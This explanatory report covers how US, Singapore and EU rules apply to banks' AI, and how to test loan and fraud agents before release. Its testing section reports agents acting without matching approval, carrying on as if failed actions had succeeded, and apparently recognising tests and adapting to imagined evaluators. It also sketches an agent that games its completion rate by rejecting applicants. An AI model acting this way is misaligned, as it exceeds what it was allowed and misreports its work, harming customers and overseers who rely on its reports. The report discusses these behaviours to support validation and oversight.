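According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI or how they manage its risks. The wording fits this, since the framework describes nearly everything a bank might do as something it "may" or "could" do. An examiner therefore can't refuse the loan agent because the bank ranked it too low or didn't rank it at all.

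The framework may still have some influence on what banks deploy. The OCC tells examiners to tailor their work to the materiality of each use, and it expects banks to run new activities safely and soundly, as it does traditional ones. A bank that expects questions about an agent's permissions and its owner has a reason to prepare answers. A good test of that preparation, from the American Banker article on unanswered questions, is whether the bank could name the person accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. According to Crowell & Moring, the new federal rule on enforcement leaves examiners their discretion over ratings, the grades that supervisors give banks. A poorly controlled agent might therefore count against a bank's rating even if it never leads to an MRA.

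SR 11-7 is the precedent for guidance that hardened in this way. The OCC seems to have had it in mind, since it repeatedly says that the framework sets no expectations, and the rule on MRAs makes it harder for examiners to turn a guide into a checklist. The framework therefore puts little outside pressure on a bank to hold back an agent. A bank can make it a real control by giving someone the power to refuse a system based on its rank, for example by requiring a named executive to approve any system in the top tier. The OCC lists "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates" among the things that may support good governance, but leaves it to the bank to create that authority.

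If examiners rely on the bank's own view of which uses are material, an agent that the bank has ranked too low gets both weaker controls and less attention from the supervisor, and the bank and its examiners may both miss the mistake. Examiners can avoid this by asking for the complete inventory and checking the permissions of a few systems from the bottom tier.

### State examiners and Singapore

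State examiners have had their own guide since 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC's. Pape describes it as material that they "may use", so it is as optional as the federal framework. Both include risk tiers, but the state guide also lists documents to request. A bank that is asked for a document it doesn't have will usually write one, even if no rule requires it. This can be useful if someone compares the document with what the agent does. Otherwise, it can slow the bank down without catching any problems. Crowell & Moring notes that the federal rule does not remove a bank's exposure to state supervisors' powers.

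Singapore has taken a firmer approach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted on guidelines for AI risk management from November 2025 to January 2026 and published a handbook with case studies in March. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Before their release, Fintech News Singapore reported that they would cover agentic AI, which the US agencies left out of SR 26-2.

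The proposed version set out what MAS expects of firms on leadership oversight, risk management systems, controls over an AI system's life cycle, and the skills and capacity to use AI, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). A supervisor in Singapore can therefore measure a bank against the text, which an OCC examiner can't do with the November framework. MAS still wants firms to match their effort to the risk, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), so a drafting assistant should not need the same treatment as a loan agent.

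Singapore's guidelines will take longer to have an effect. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability start a year later. A bank in Singapore could release a loan agent now and run it for almost two years before the life cycle requirements apply. The OCC's examiners can use their framework immediately, though they can insist on much less. Under the EU AI Act, banks make only part of the decision about rank, because the law lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

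### The case for a lighter touch, and how ranks go out of date

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly. She also said she was working with regulators in other countries to emphasise innovation in banking (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

The argument for ranking is that banks have few reviewers. A bank might have 200 uses of AI, ten of which can move money or block a customer's account. If a full review takes 15 working days, reviewing everything would take 3,000 days, or about 14 people for a year. Giving the other 190 a one-day check and reviewing only the ten in full would take 340 days, which two people could manage. The bank could then double the time it spends on the ten and still save most of the time. Delaying a drafting assistant by months protects nobody, and it teaches staff to see the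 whole procedure as an obstacle. Most uses of AI in banks also seem to be lower-risk. According to ProSight, the OCC found in spring 2026 that banks generally limited generative and agentic AI to specific uses, mainly productivity and customer experience tools, with people accountable for the results.

The same OCC assessment adds that banks may consider broader uses over time, which can make an agent's rank wrong. A light review is safe only while the rank is right. The drafting assistant might start with policy manuals and then get access to customer files, because its memos would be better. Next it drafts letters to customers who have fallen behind on their loans, and staff read each one before sending it. Later they approve the letters in batches, and eventually the routine ones go out automatically. The bank then has an AI system in its lowest tier that writes to indebted customers by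 itself, though no one ever proposed one.

In June, Quartz (2026) reported that examiners were paying particular attention to whether AI tools use information without authorisation.

The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, warns that classification errors can compound and create blind spots. Its example is AAA, the highest credit rating. In the early 2000s, investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from corporate debt to securities made by repackaging the riskier slices of other debt. Those securities were riskier than others with the same rating from the start, whereas the drafting assistant's low rank was correct when it was assigned. In both cases, though, people relied on the label and stopped examining what it described.

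So the reply to Bowman mainly adds a condition to lighter treatment. The OCC's framework allows for reassessment when a use changes materially, but each change to the assistant was small enough for its owner to call it immaterial. A bank can close this gap with little effort by ranking the system again whenever it gains a permission, whether to read a new data source, send a message, move money or skip an approval. The reviewer should compare the system with the version the bank originally ranked, not with last month's, because the changes look minor individually but not together.

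## Testing an agent before release

Because the loan agent is in the bank's top tier, the bank has reason to test it more thoroughly than almost anything else it runs. Banks already have a demanding testing method called validation, which they developed for calculations such as credit scores. Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes agents, but a bank's reviewers know validation best and are likely to start with it.

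### How a bank validates a credit score

SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve, OCC, and FDIC, describes three parts of validation. To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers look at how the developers designed the model, which data and assumptions they chose, and how they tested it during development. For the loan agent's credit score, a reviewer would ask why the formula weighs debt against income as it does, and whether the data include a recession.

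In outcomes analysis, reviewers compare the model's output with what happened. Suppose a credit model gave 40,000 past borrowers a 2% risk of default, so about 800 were expected to default. If 1,200 did, the real rate was 3%, and the bank has to adjust the model, rebuild it or stop relying on it for that group. In ongoing monitoring, staff keep making such comparisons after release, as customers, products and the economy change.

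Effective challenge is review by independent experts with the standing to get a model changed. It keeps the lending department from filing the finding about the 1,200 defaults without acting on it. AI agents can now help reviewers by reading submissions and drafting findings. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) warns that comparing agent-assisted review with manual review credits the agent with gains that come from digitising the evidence and automating routine tests. A bank that uses an agent to help validate the loan agent should check whether both run on the same language model, because they might then misread a payslip in the same way.

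All this suits a credit score because the score is a fixed formula. The same application always gets the same score, the bank decides when to change the formula, and within a year or two the bank can tell from defaults whether the formula was right.

### Where the method breaks down

*Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that traditional validation assumes reviewers can know a model's inputs, workings and outputs when the bank registers it. That assumption fails for agents in several ways.

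An agent has no stated theory to review. A reviewer can judge whether the loan agent's written instructions are sensible, but they don't explain why the language model picked one figure on a payslip and not another, and the vendor may not disclose how it built the model. The agencies accept in SR 26-2 that examining the theory is impractical for some models, and suggest alternatives such as benchmarking against other models. A bank could give the same 500 payslips to the language model and to its own staff and look into every disagreement. This would find misreadings but not their causes, so nobody could be sure which other payslips the model would misread.

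Results also differ from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt each task five times, turning off the randomness in how a model chooses its words wherever the vendor allowed it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it every time, and the researchers point to causes such as rounding in calculations and load on the vendor's servers. Some variation is harmless, such as different wording in two letters asking for a missing page. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) separates harmless variation from factual differences, which it counts only when the figures or the cited sources change.

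The model a bank rents can change without the bank doing anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore records the model version, tools, credentials and operating environment as part of what the bank has tested. Under this approach, a model change that can alter the tested behaviour normally invalidates the test result. Michael Hsu is a former head of the OCC, and his co-authors include academics and staff of MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

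Errors build up over steps. Suppose the loan agent takes 20 steps to handle an application, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If errors are independent, all 20 steps succeed 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%. Around 360 of the day's 2,000 applications would go wrong somewhere. To get the whole task to 99%, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time, or fail once in 2,000 steps. But errors may not be independent. If they cluster in the same difficult applications, such as those with blurred scans, the overall success rate could be anywhere between 82% and 99%. An agent may also notice and repair an early mistake. A reviewer can't tell whether errors cluster or get repaired by testing steps separately, so the bank has to test complete applications.

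Finally, an agent can cause harm through its actions as well as its estimates. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, notes that an autonomous system can make accurate forecasts and still decide badly, or get good results from poor beliefs. The loan agent might obtain a correct score and then pay the money into the wrong account. Comparing scores with defaults would not reveal this error for months, and even then it would look like any other unpaid loan.

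### How many trials are enough

If an agent fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is about 5%. A bank that sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 1%. When no trials fail, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

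A 1% bound on the failure rate still allows the loan agent 20 bad loans a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, or two a day, takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number needed to about 4,700. If an employee spends ten minutes checking each result, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, or about three months' work for one person. The bank would have to repeat the trials after each change of model, so quarterly updates from the vendor would make the checking a full-time job.

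The arithmetic also holds only if the trials resemble the agent's real work. Running 30 applications ten times each does not count as 300 trials, because the agent may fail on a kind of application that isn't among the 30. Rare dangers need their own trials. If one application in 200 contains a forged payslip, a random sample of 300 will include one or two forgeries, too few to estimate how often the agent accepts them. To show that the agent misses no more than 1% of forgeries, the bank needs to test it on about 300 of them and find no misses.

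The fraud agent needs far more trials because it makes more decisions. If it assessed 300,000 honest accounts a night, a failure rate of 1% would mean 3,000 wrongful freezes. Keeping them to ten a night would require a failure rate of one in 30,000, and demonstrating that rate would take about 90,000 trials without a failure. The bank can run that many only because it can replay recorded transactions from accounts it now knows were honest. It can't test the loan agent's letters this way, since past applicants never replied to them.

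### What repeated tests have found

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Half the tasks were single assignments. The other half were conversations in which a simulated employee supplied information, approved actions and changed instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. An attempt passed in full only if the agent met every requirement. Rupawalla also audited nine of the conversation tasks to see whether agents acted without approval or used an amount other than the one approved.

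| Model | Single assignments: attempts passed | Single assignments: all eight passed | Conversations: attempts passed | Conversations: all eight passed | Acted without matching approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 tasks | 36.5% | 1 of 25 tasks | 17 of 64 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 tasks | 44.0% | 2 of 25 tasks | 11 of 61 attempts |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 tasks | 36.5% | 0 of 25 tasks | 0 of 67 attempts |
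| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 tasks | 42.5% | 5 of 25 tasks | 13 of 63 attempts |

A bank that chose a model by average completion rate would pick Sol or Opus, but only Grok never broke the approval rule. Grok may have had an advantage because it also played the simulated employee for all four models. The safer conclusion is that completion rates don't predict whether an agent respects approvals.

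The mistakes were often ones a bank might not notice. In one task, agents had to credit a customer for returned payments and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again. In another, several agents distributed exactly $40,000 among three partners, as instructed, but paid one of them $165 too much at the expense of the other two. Agents also left out required actions in 173 of the 574 single-assignment attempts in which they reached an acceptable decision.

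Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised. The pass rates are weak evidence of how the loan agent would perform, because its job is narrower and the bank can refine its instructions. They are also imprecise, because each half has only 25 tasks. Sol's 55%, for example, has a 95% interval from 39.5% to 70%. The kinds of error are more likely than the pass rates to apply to the loan agent, because any agent that moves money has to get permissions, amounts and recipients right at the same time.

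Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, 104 of them from an online bank's internal IT support. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of runs, and it succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks. If it had failed at random, at the same rate on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of them, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of runs but in all 20 on only 17.6% of tasks, so there were many more tasks that it completed in some runs but not in others.

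A bank should prefer an agent that consistently fails on the same tasks to one that fails unpredictably, even if their average success rates are the same. The bank can give the first agent the tasks it always gets right and send the rest to staff, but it can't identify a safe set of tasks for the second. This is also a reason to run at least part of the test set many times, although repetition doesn't increase the number of different applications tested.

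Li and colleagues found that in an average of 80% of the failed runs, the agent had not recovered from a tool error, a failed lookup or a similar problem, and had sometimes carried on as if the action had succeeded. Similarly, the loan agent might send a payment request that times out, then write to tell the applicant that the money is on its way.

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability improved far less than accuracy. Models coped well with deliberately introduced technical faults, but many did worse when a request was reworded. In the customer service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules, though the newest models broke the rules much less often than earlier ones. These tasks all concerned an airline, and only 26 of the original 50 were used because an earlier review had found errors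 in the rest.

### Two proposed ways to validate agents

Dixon proposes testing an agent in layers. He treats it as a decision-maker that can't observe the true state of the world, and separately tests what it observes, believes, forecasts and does, and whether it is pursuing the right objective. For the loan agent, the true state includes the applicant's real income. If the agent misread a payslip, a reviewer who looked only at its decisions would see a bad loan, while one who checked each layer would trace the loan to a false belief about income. The bank would then know to fix how the agent reads documents and leave the score alone.

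Dixon measures beliefs partly by the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities an agent states and what turns out to be true. An agent that gives a payslip a 90% chance of being genuine and a 10% chance of being forged scores 0.02 if it is genuine (0.1² + 0.1²) and 1.62 if it is forged (0.9² + 0.9²). A low average over many documents means the agent is usually right and suitably unsure when it might be wrong. A bank could use this score to decide when the agent should pass a case to a person.

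Dixon's only demonstration is an agent that manages an investment portfolio. Examining its beliefs showed that it kept assigning a high probability to a crisis while markets were fairly calm, a problem that returns alone might have hidden. He suggests the list of possible market states was too crude, so several kinds of uncertainty were classed as "crisis". The loan agent could have the same problem if it had to call every payslip either genuine or forged, with no category for a genuine one that contains a typing error. The method also requires the agent to state its beliefs, and a language model's stated confidence may not match what drives its actions.

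Hsu and colleagues start from what the bank claims about an agent. They define the scope of the claim as S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C), where T is how much the agent does without a person, O is the setting it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. For the loan agent, the bank might claim that it decides on consumer loans of up to €20,000 and pays them out without prior approval. Under this claim, the agent would be allowed to write to applicants and pay into accounts in their names, but not to move other money or change its own permissions. It would work under a software cap, with every action logged.

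Each part of the claim gives the reviewer something to disprove. If the agent's credentials let it pay into any account, for example, the reviewer can reject the claim without running a test. Hsu and colleagues also set floors, which are conditions the agent must meet however good its average is. A single attempt at a forbidden action could be enough to fail. Under such a rule, the three models that acted without matching approval in Bank-World would have failed the approval test despite their higher scores elsewhere.

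One scheme has three levels of evidence. At the lowest, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the middle level, the bank tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor does the testing. The overall grade is the lowest grade given to any part, so independent testing of the controls can't make up for an untested claim about what the agent is permitted to do.

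The proposal is still a working draft, with no results from banks that have used it. It does not specify how many times to repeat a test or which changes require a full retest. Even so, it suits an agent better than a single accuracy figure does, because a reviewer can tell exactly which permissions the evidence covers.

### What a defensible test file holds

The test file should let someone who took no part in the testing repeat it and dispute the result. Its main part is a set of tasks with known correct answers. For the loan agent, these are several thousand different applications, including ordinary and borderline cases and some with missing or conflicting documents. Staff should check the answer key before testing begins, since the faulty airline tasks show how easily a test can mark correct work as wrong.

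The bank has to check more than final balances. In one Bank-World task, an agent allocated a customer's money without asking how the customer wanted it divided, and the simulated employee later accepted the result. Rupawalla's checks still marked the attempt as a failure because the agent had moved the money before anyone told it how to divide it. For the loan agent, the file should record the amount, the recipient, and who approved what and in which order.

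Automated graders make large test sets practical, but they limit how low a failure rate a bank can prove. In Bank-World, two models graded the same 800 single-assignment attempts and gave different pass-or-fail verdicts on 2.2% of them. That is more than 20 times the 0.1% failure rate the bank hopes to demonstrate. Software should therefore check whatever it can check exactly, such as amounts and account numbers, and people should review the disputed cases.

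The bank can use simulated customers to test how an agent handles conversations. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a benchmark, τ-Banking, in which a separate language model plays a customer with a hidden personality and goal. The agent must search about 700 policy documents to find the bank's rules, and a task counts as solved only if the agent succeeds in every trial. The customers in Li and colleagues' tests were cooperative, which probably raised the agents' scores. The bank's own simulated customers should include people who change their minds, send the wrong document or lie about their debts.

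The file needs a separate section for adversarial inputs, with forged payslips, documents that contain hidden instructions to the agent, and tools that fail halfway through a payment. The bank should also test the limits on the agent's permissions. A tester can have the agent request a €25,000 payment that exceeds its cap and confirm that the payment software blocks it. If the agent declines to make the request, the test hasn't shown whether the cap works.

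The last part is a plan for staged release. For the loan agent, it might look like this.

| Stage | What the agent does | Most it can pay out in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Decides on real applications, but only loan officers' decisions take effect | Nothing |
| Proposal | Proposes decisions, and staff approve each one | Nothing without approval |
| Limited | Decides and pays on 100 applications a day, up to €1,000 each | €100,000 |
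| Full | Decides and pays on 2,000 applications a day, up to €20,000 each | €40 million |

In the shadow stage, the bank can collect 3,000 real applications in two days, but it still has to investigate each disagreement between the agent and the officer, because either may be wrong. In SR 26-2, the agencies allow something similar for models. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, sound practice includes limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

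Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to production. Staged release works only if the bank sets those levels in advance and names someone who can refuse the next stage. Otherwise, a team under pressure to expand can decide afterwards that the results were good enough. The stages should also last long enough for mistakes to surface. A bank may not discover a forged payslip until the borrower misses the first repayment, so a two-week limited stage would end too soon to reveal the loss. When the vendor changes the model, the agent should go back to the shadow stage.

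### Faults that would still get through

A reviewer can test only for situations that somebody has thought of. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that analysts generally can't list an agent's dangerous scenarios in advance. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) warns that when an agent pursues its goal in an unexpected way, the problems can be hard to spot in real time and can compound as it keeps working in the bank's systems. For example, the loan agent might learn from its instructions that incomplete applications count against it, and start rejecting applicants instead of asking them for the missing page. Each rejection would look reasonable, and the agent's completion rate would go up.

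Fraudsters also adapt. The 300 forgeries in the test file use methods the bank knew about when it compiled the file. Once the agent is live, fraudsters can submit slightly different forgeries until one works, then reuse it. The 1% bound doesn't cover this, because it holds only if new forgeries resemble the ones in the test.

Agents may also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. During the development of Bank-World, one model's reasoning included the line "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions", and the model split a credit in two to meet that imagined requirement. Another agent described an email as "likely planted". The split credit did no harm, but a model that is more careful when it detects a test would look safer in the test than in use. Hsu and colleagues list this among their open questions. The shadow stage helps because the applications are real, but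 the agent might still detect that its payments have no effect.

Wrong refusals are the hardest fault to find, because applicants the agent turns down never get to repay. The bank could have loan officers review a random sample of refusals and lend to some of the applicants anyway, which would lead to a few extra defaults. Without such a sample, the agent could turn away good borrowers for years while its default rate stayed low.

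## Meeting the EU AI Act's rules on credit decisions

SR 26-2 doesn't require a US bank to run any of these tests on its loan agent. The EU's AI Act will make many of the tests legal duties from 2 December 2027, a start date that legislators postponed from 2 August 2026. The Act classifies systems by purpose, whereas the US agencies classified them by method. Under the Act, a bank that replaces its statistical score with a language model keeps the same duties, because both assess whether people can repay.

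### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III to the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Point 5(b) covers AI systems whose provider intends them to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except systems that detect financial fraud. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents all count as evidence of what it intends. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but the list is exhaustive, so a supervisor can't treat an unlisted system as high-risk even if they think it is dangerous.

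The European Commission explained how it reads the list in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version. The table applies the draft to the two invented agents and some similar systems.

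| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loan agent | Yes | It judges whether individuals can repay |
| Loan agent with an officer approving every decision | Yes | Approval doesn't change the agent's purpose |
| Payslip reader that copies figures for a loan officer | Probably not | It does a narrow procedural task |
| Assistant that helps applicants fill in the form | No | It takes no part in the assessment |
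| System that watches existing loans for signs of default | No | The bank has already granted the credit |
| System that assesses loans to companies | No | A company is not a natural person |
| System that approves only holiday loans | No | The Commission regards such loans as non-essential |
| Fraud agent | No | It doesn't judge creditworthiness |

Banks are most likely to misjudge the effect of human approval. A bank could give the loan agent a lower risk ranking under the OCC's framework if staff released each payment, but the agent would still be high-risk under the Act because an officer's approval doesn't change the agent's purpose.

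The Act treats lending to firms more lightly than lending to individuals. The regional bank's "AI Approver Assistant", which drafts credit proposals for small firms, would fall outside point 5(b) if used in the EU, as long as it didn't evaluate the owners' personal finances.

The exclusion of holiday loans is harder to defend. The Commission groups leisure and travel loans with premium credit cards and margin trading as things people can do without. That makes sense if the danger is a wrong refusal, but less sense if the danger is an unaffordable loan, since a €5,000 debt is equally hard to repay whatever the borrower spent it on. The exclusion doesn't cover the loan agent anyway, because the agent lends for any purpose and the bank would have to show that it handled only non-essential loans.

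### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that does not materially influence decisions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has finished, look for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, or prepare for an assessment.

An AI tool that only copies income figures from payslips, which a loan officer then checks against the documents, has a good claim to the exemption because the Act lists turning unstructured documents into structured data as an example of a narrow task. The tool loses that claim if it recommends a decision, because the European Commission regards a specific recommendation or evaluation as decisive.

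The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as a person's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A document reader that records an applicant's monthly income as €2,400 isn't profiling. If it also labels the income "unstable", it is evaluating the applicant's finances, and the bank loses the exemption. This rule applies only to systems already on the list of high-risk uses, so the fraud agent doesn't become high-risk by evaluating customers' behaviour.

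When several components together influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission treats them as one system, and it explicitly includes agentic AI whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The payslip reader therefore loses its exemption when the bank builds it into the loan agent. SR 26-2 has nearly the opposite result, because it covers only the score. A bank that keeps one inventory for both regions should record the two classifications separately, because a component marked "out of scope" in the US may be part of a high-risk system in Europe.

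No authority approves an exemption in advance. The provider assesses its own system, documents the assessment and registers the system in an EU database. Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty when they amended the Act this year but reduced the information that providers must enter, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026). The register at least gives supervisors a list of the systems whose providers have claimed the exemption.

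### Why the fraud agent is not high-risk

The fraud agent doesn't judge whether customers can repay, so it is outside point 5(b) even without the exception for fraud detection. The European Commission counts bank accounts and payment services among essential private services, but only in connection with systems that judge creditworthiness. Yet the fraud agent can harm customers more suddenly than the loan agent. If it wrongly froze 3,000 accounts overnight, the Act would not give those customers a right to an explanation, nor would it have required the bank to assess the risk to their rights beforehand. They would have to rely on other law, such as the rule on automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

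Banks have to stop fraud quickly, and a detailed explanation of why an account looked suspicious would be useful to a thief. These reasons for exempting fraud systems apply better to software that alerts an analyst than to an agent that acts on the alert itself. The Act refers to "detecting" fraud, and freezing an account is a separate step. To cover freezes, legislators would need to add an entry to Annex III. The Commission must review that list every year and could propose the change then.

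According to DLA Piper (2026), the exception covers only systems whose main purpose is fraud detection and doesn't extend to checks for money laundering. Those checks usually stay outside the high-risk category anyway, because they don't assess credit. But if the bank had the fraud agent cut the overdrafts of customers who seemed unlikely to repay, the agent would be assessing creditworthiness for an essential service, and the bank would have a high-risk system that it hadn't planned to build. William Fry, a law firm, points out that there is no equivalent exception for systems that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance.

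The draft is unclear about tools that look for forged payslips. The Commission treats them as a typical example of fraud detection and keeps them outside point 5(b), even if a credit assessment uses their output. But it also says that a system split into parts should be assessed as a whole. A forgery detector that runs separately and serves the entire bank is probably exempt. If the detector exists only as a step inside the loan agent, it is safer to include it in the agent's documentation.

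### When a bank becomes the provider

The Act puts most duties on the provider of an AI system and fewer on the deployer. The hypothetical bank is both, because it built the loan agent around a rented language model and puts it into service under its own name. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes developing it for one's own use.

A bank that buys a finished loan agent and follows the vendor's instructions is only a deployer. Under Article 25 it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last could easily happen by accident. A bank might buy a customer service assistant to answer questions about opening hours, later give it access to income data, and finally let it turn down loan applicants. The bank would then have the same obligations as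 a company that makes credit software.

In that case, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original vendor to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing. The vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank's buyers should look for such a clause before anyone connects the assistant to lending, because afterwards the bank may have a provider's duties without the information to meet them.

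### What the provider must do before release

Under the Act, the bank must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the agent against metrics and thresholds that the bank has defined in advance. The staged release plan needed such tests anyway, and the Act makes them a legal requirement. The bank must also reach and declare an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify whether that means one bad loan in 100 or one in 1,000.

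Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must check them for bias. The bank can meet these requirements for its credit score but not for the language model, whose training data it has never seen, so it has to rely on its own test set for that part of the agent. Detecting bias sometimes requires sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The Act allows providers to use such data to find and correct bias, but only if they can't do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The provider must keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected.

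The agent must also log events automatically, and the bank has to keep the logs for at least six months. That is too short for a loan, because a borrower whose income the agent misread as €24,000 a month may take a year to default. Without the log, nobody could tell whether the default was due to the misread payslip or to bad luck. It makes sense to keep the logs for as long as the loan is outstanding, if data protection law allows it.

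The remaining work includes technical documentation, protection against manipulated inputs, and a design that lets people oversee the agent. The bank then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration, and registers the agent. No outside assessor has to approve it, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that independent assessment bodies currently cover. So, as in the United States, only the bank's own staff can refuse the loan agent before release. In Europe, though, someone at the bank has to sign a legal declaration, and a false one can lead to a fine.

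### What the bank owes applicants

As a deployer, the bank must tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is involved in the decision. Before first use, it must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, which few private companies other than lenders and life and health insurers have to do. In this assessment, the bank describes how and how often it will use the agent, which groups of people it affects and how it might harm them, who will oversee the agent, and what happens when something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The bank must then notify the authority of the results but need not wait for a reply.

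The value of the assessment depends on whether anyone tests what it describes. An entry such as "Risk of discrimination: low, monitored quarterly" could fill in the form without any test behind it. A bank doing a useful assessment would note that seasonal workers and people with foreign employers have unusual payslips, then measure how often the agent misreads those compared with standard ones. Banks can reduce the paperwork by reusing parts of the impact assessment that the GDPR already requires, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, will develop a template questionnaire.

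Article 86 gives a person harmed by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This may be the Act's best tool for finding faults because it can expose mistaken refusals, which never show up in the bank's default figures. An applicant who learns that the agent recorded their income as €240 a month will spot the error because they know the real figure.

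This works only if the bank builds the explanation from the log, using the figures the agent extracted, the score and the cut-off. If the bank instead asks the language model why it refused credit, its fluent answer may have little to do with how the decision was made.

### Meeting the duties through existing banking rules

The Act lets banks meet some of these requirements through work they already do. If a bank's internal governance complies with EU financial law, it satisfies the Act's requirement for a quality management system, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. The same governance satisfies the deployer's duty to monitor the system. The bank can also keep the agent's documentation and logs among the records that financial law already requires.

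In November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts much of the detailed rulebook for banks, compared the Act with banking and payments law, focusing on credit assessments of individuals. It found no significant contradictions and described the Act as complementary to the existing rules. It saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise its existing ones, though it expected banks to put some effort into complying with both sets of rules together.

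The comparison suggests that the texts conflict little, but it barely covers cost, and no supervisor had yet applied the high-risk rules to a bank. The two sets of rules also protect different things. Banking rules mostly protect the bank from loss and borrowers from debts they can't afford. A wrongly refused applicant causes the bank no loss and takes on no debt, so a bank could follow its lending rules perfectly and never notice wrongful refusals. A well-run bank will probably need to do the most extra work on the rights assessment, the search for bias and the explanation.

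### Supervisors, fines and the maker of the model

The national financial supervisor normally enforces the Act for banks, although a member state can appoint another authority. The invented bank is large enough for the European Central Bank to supervise it directly, but a national authority would still enforce the Act for it.

The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built by the same company or corporate group that made the underlying general-purpose model, except for financial institutions' systems. If an AI company built a loan agent on its own model and sold the finished product to a bank, the AI Office would supervise the seller while the national authority supervised the bank. Both would need to be involved if a fault lay partly in the product and partly in how the bank used it.

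A provider or deployer that breaches its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Act doesn't list the fundamental rights assessment or the right to an explanation among the duties covered by this fine, so the penalty for neglecting them depends on each member state's rules. Some countries may therefore set the lowest penalties for the two duties that help applicants most.

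The maker of the rented language model has its own duties, regardless of how the bank uses the model. It must document the model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. The Commission enforces these rules, and has been able to do so since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

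These rules do not make the model's maker responsible for the loan decisions, but it must sign a written agreement with the bank on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council have now made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The Act exempts suppliers of free open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. So on paper, a company that lets anyone download its model must also sign an agreement with the bank, though it is hard to see how a bank would get one from a company it has no dealings with.

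### The delay to December 2027

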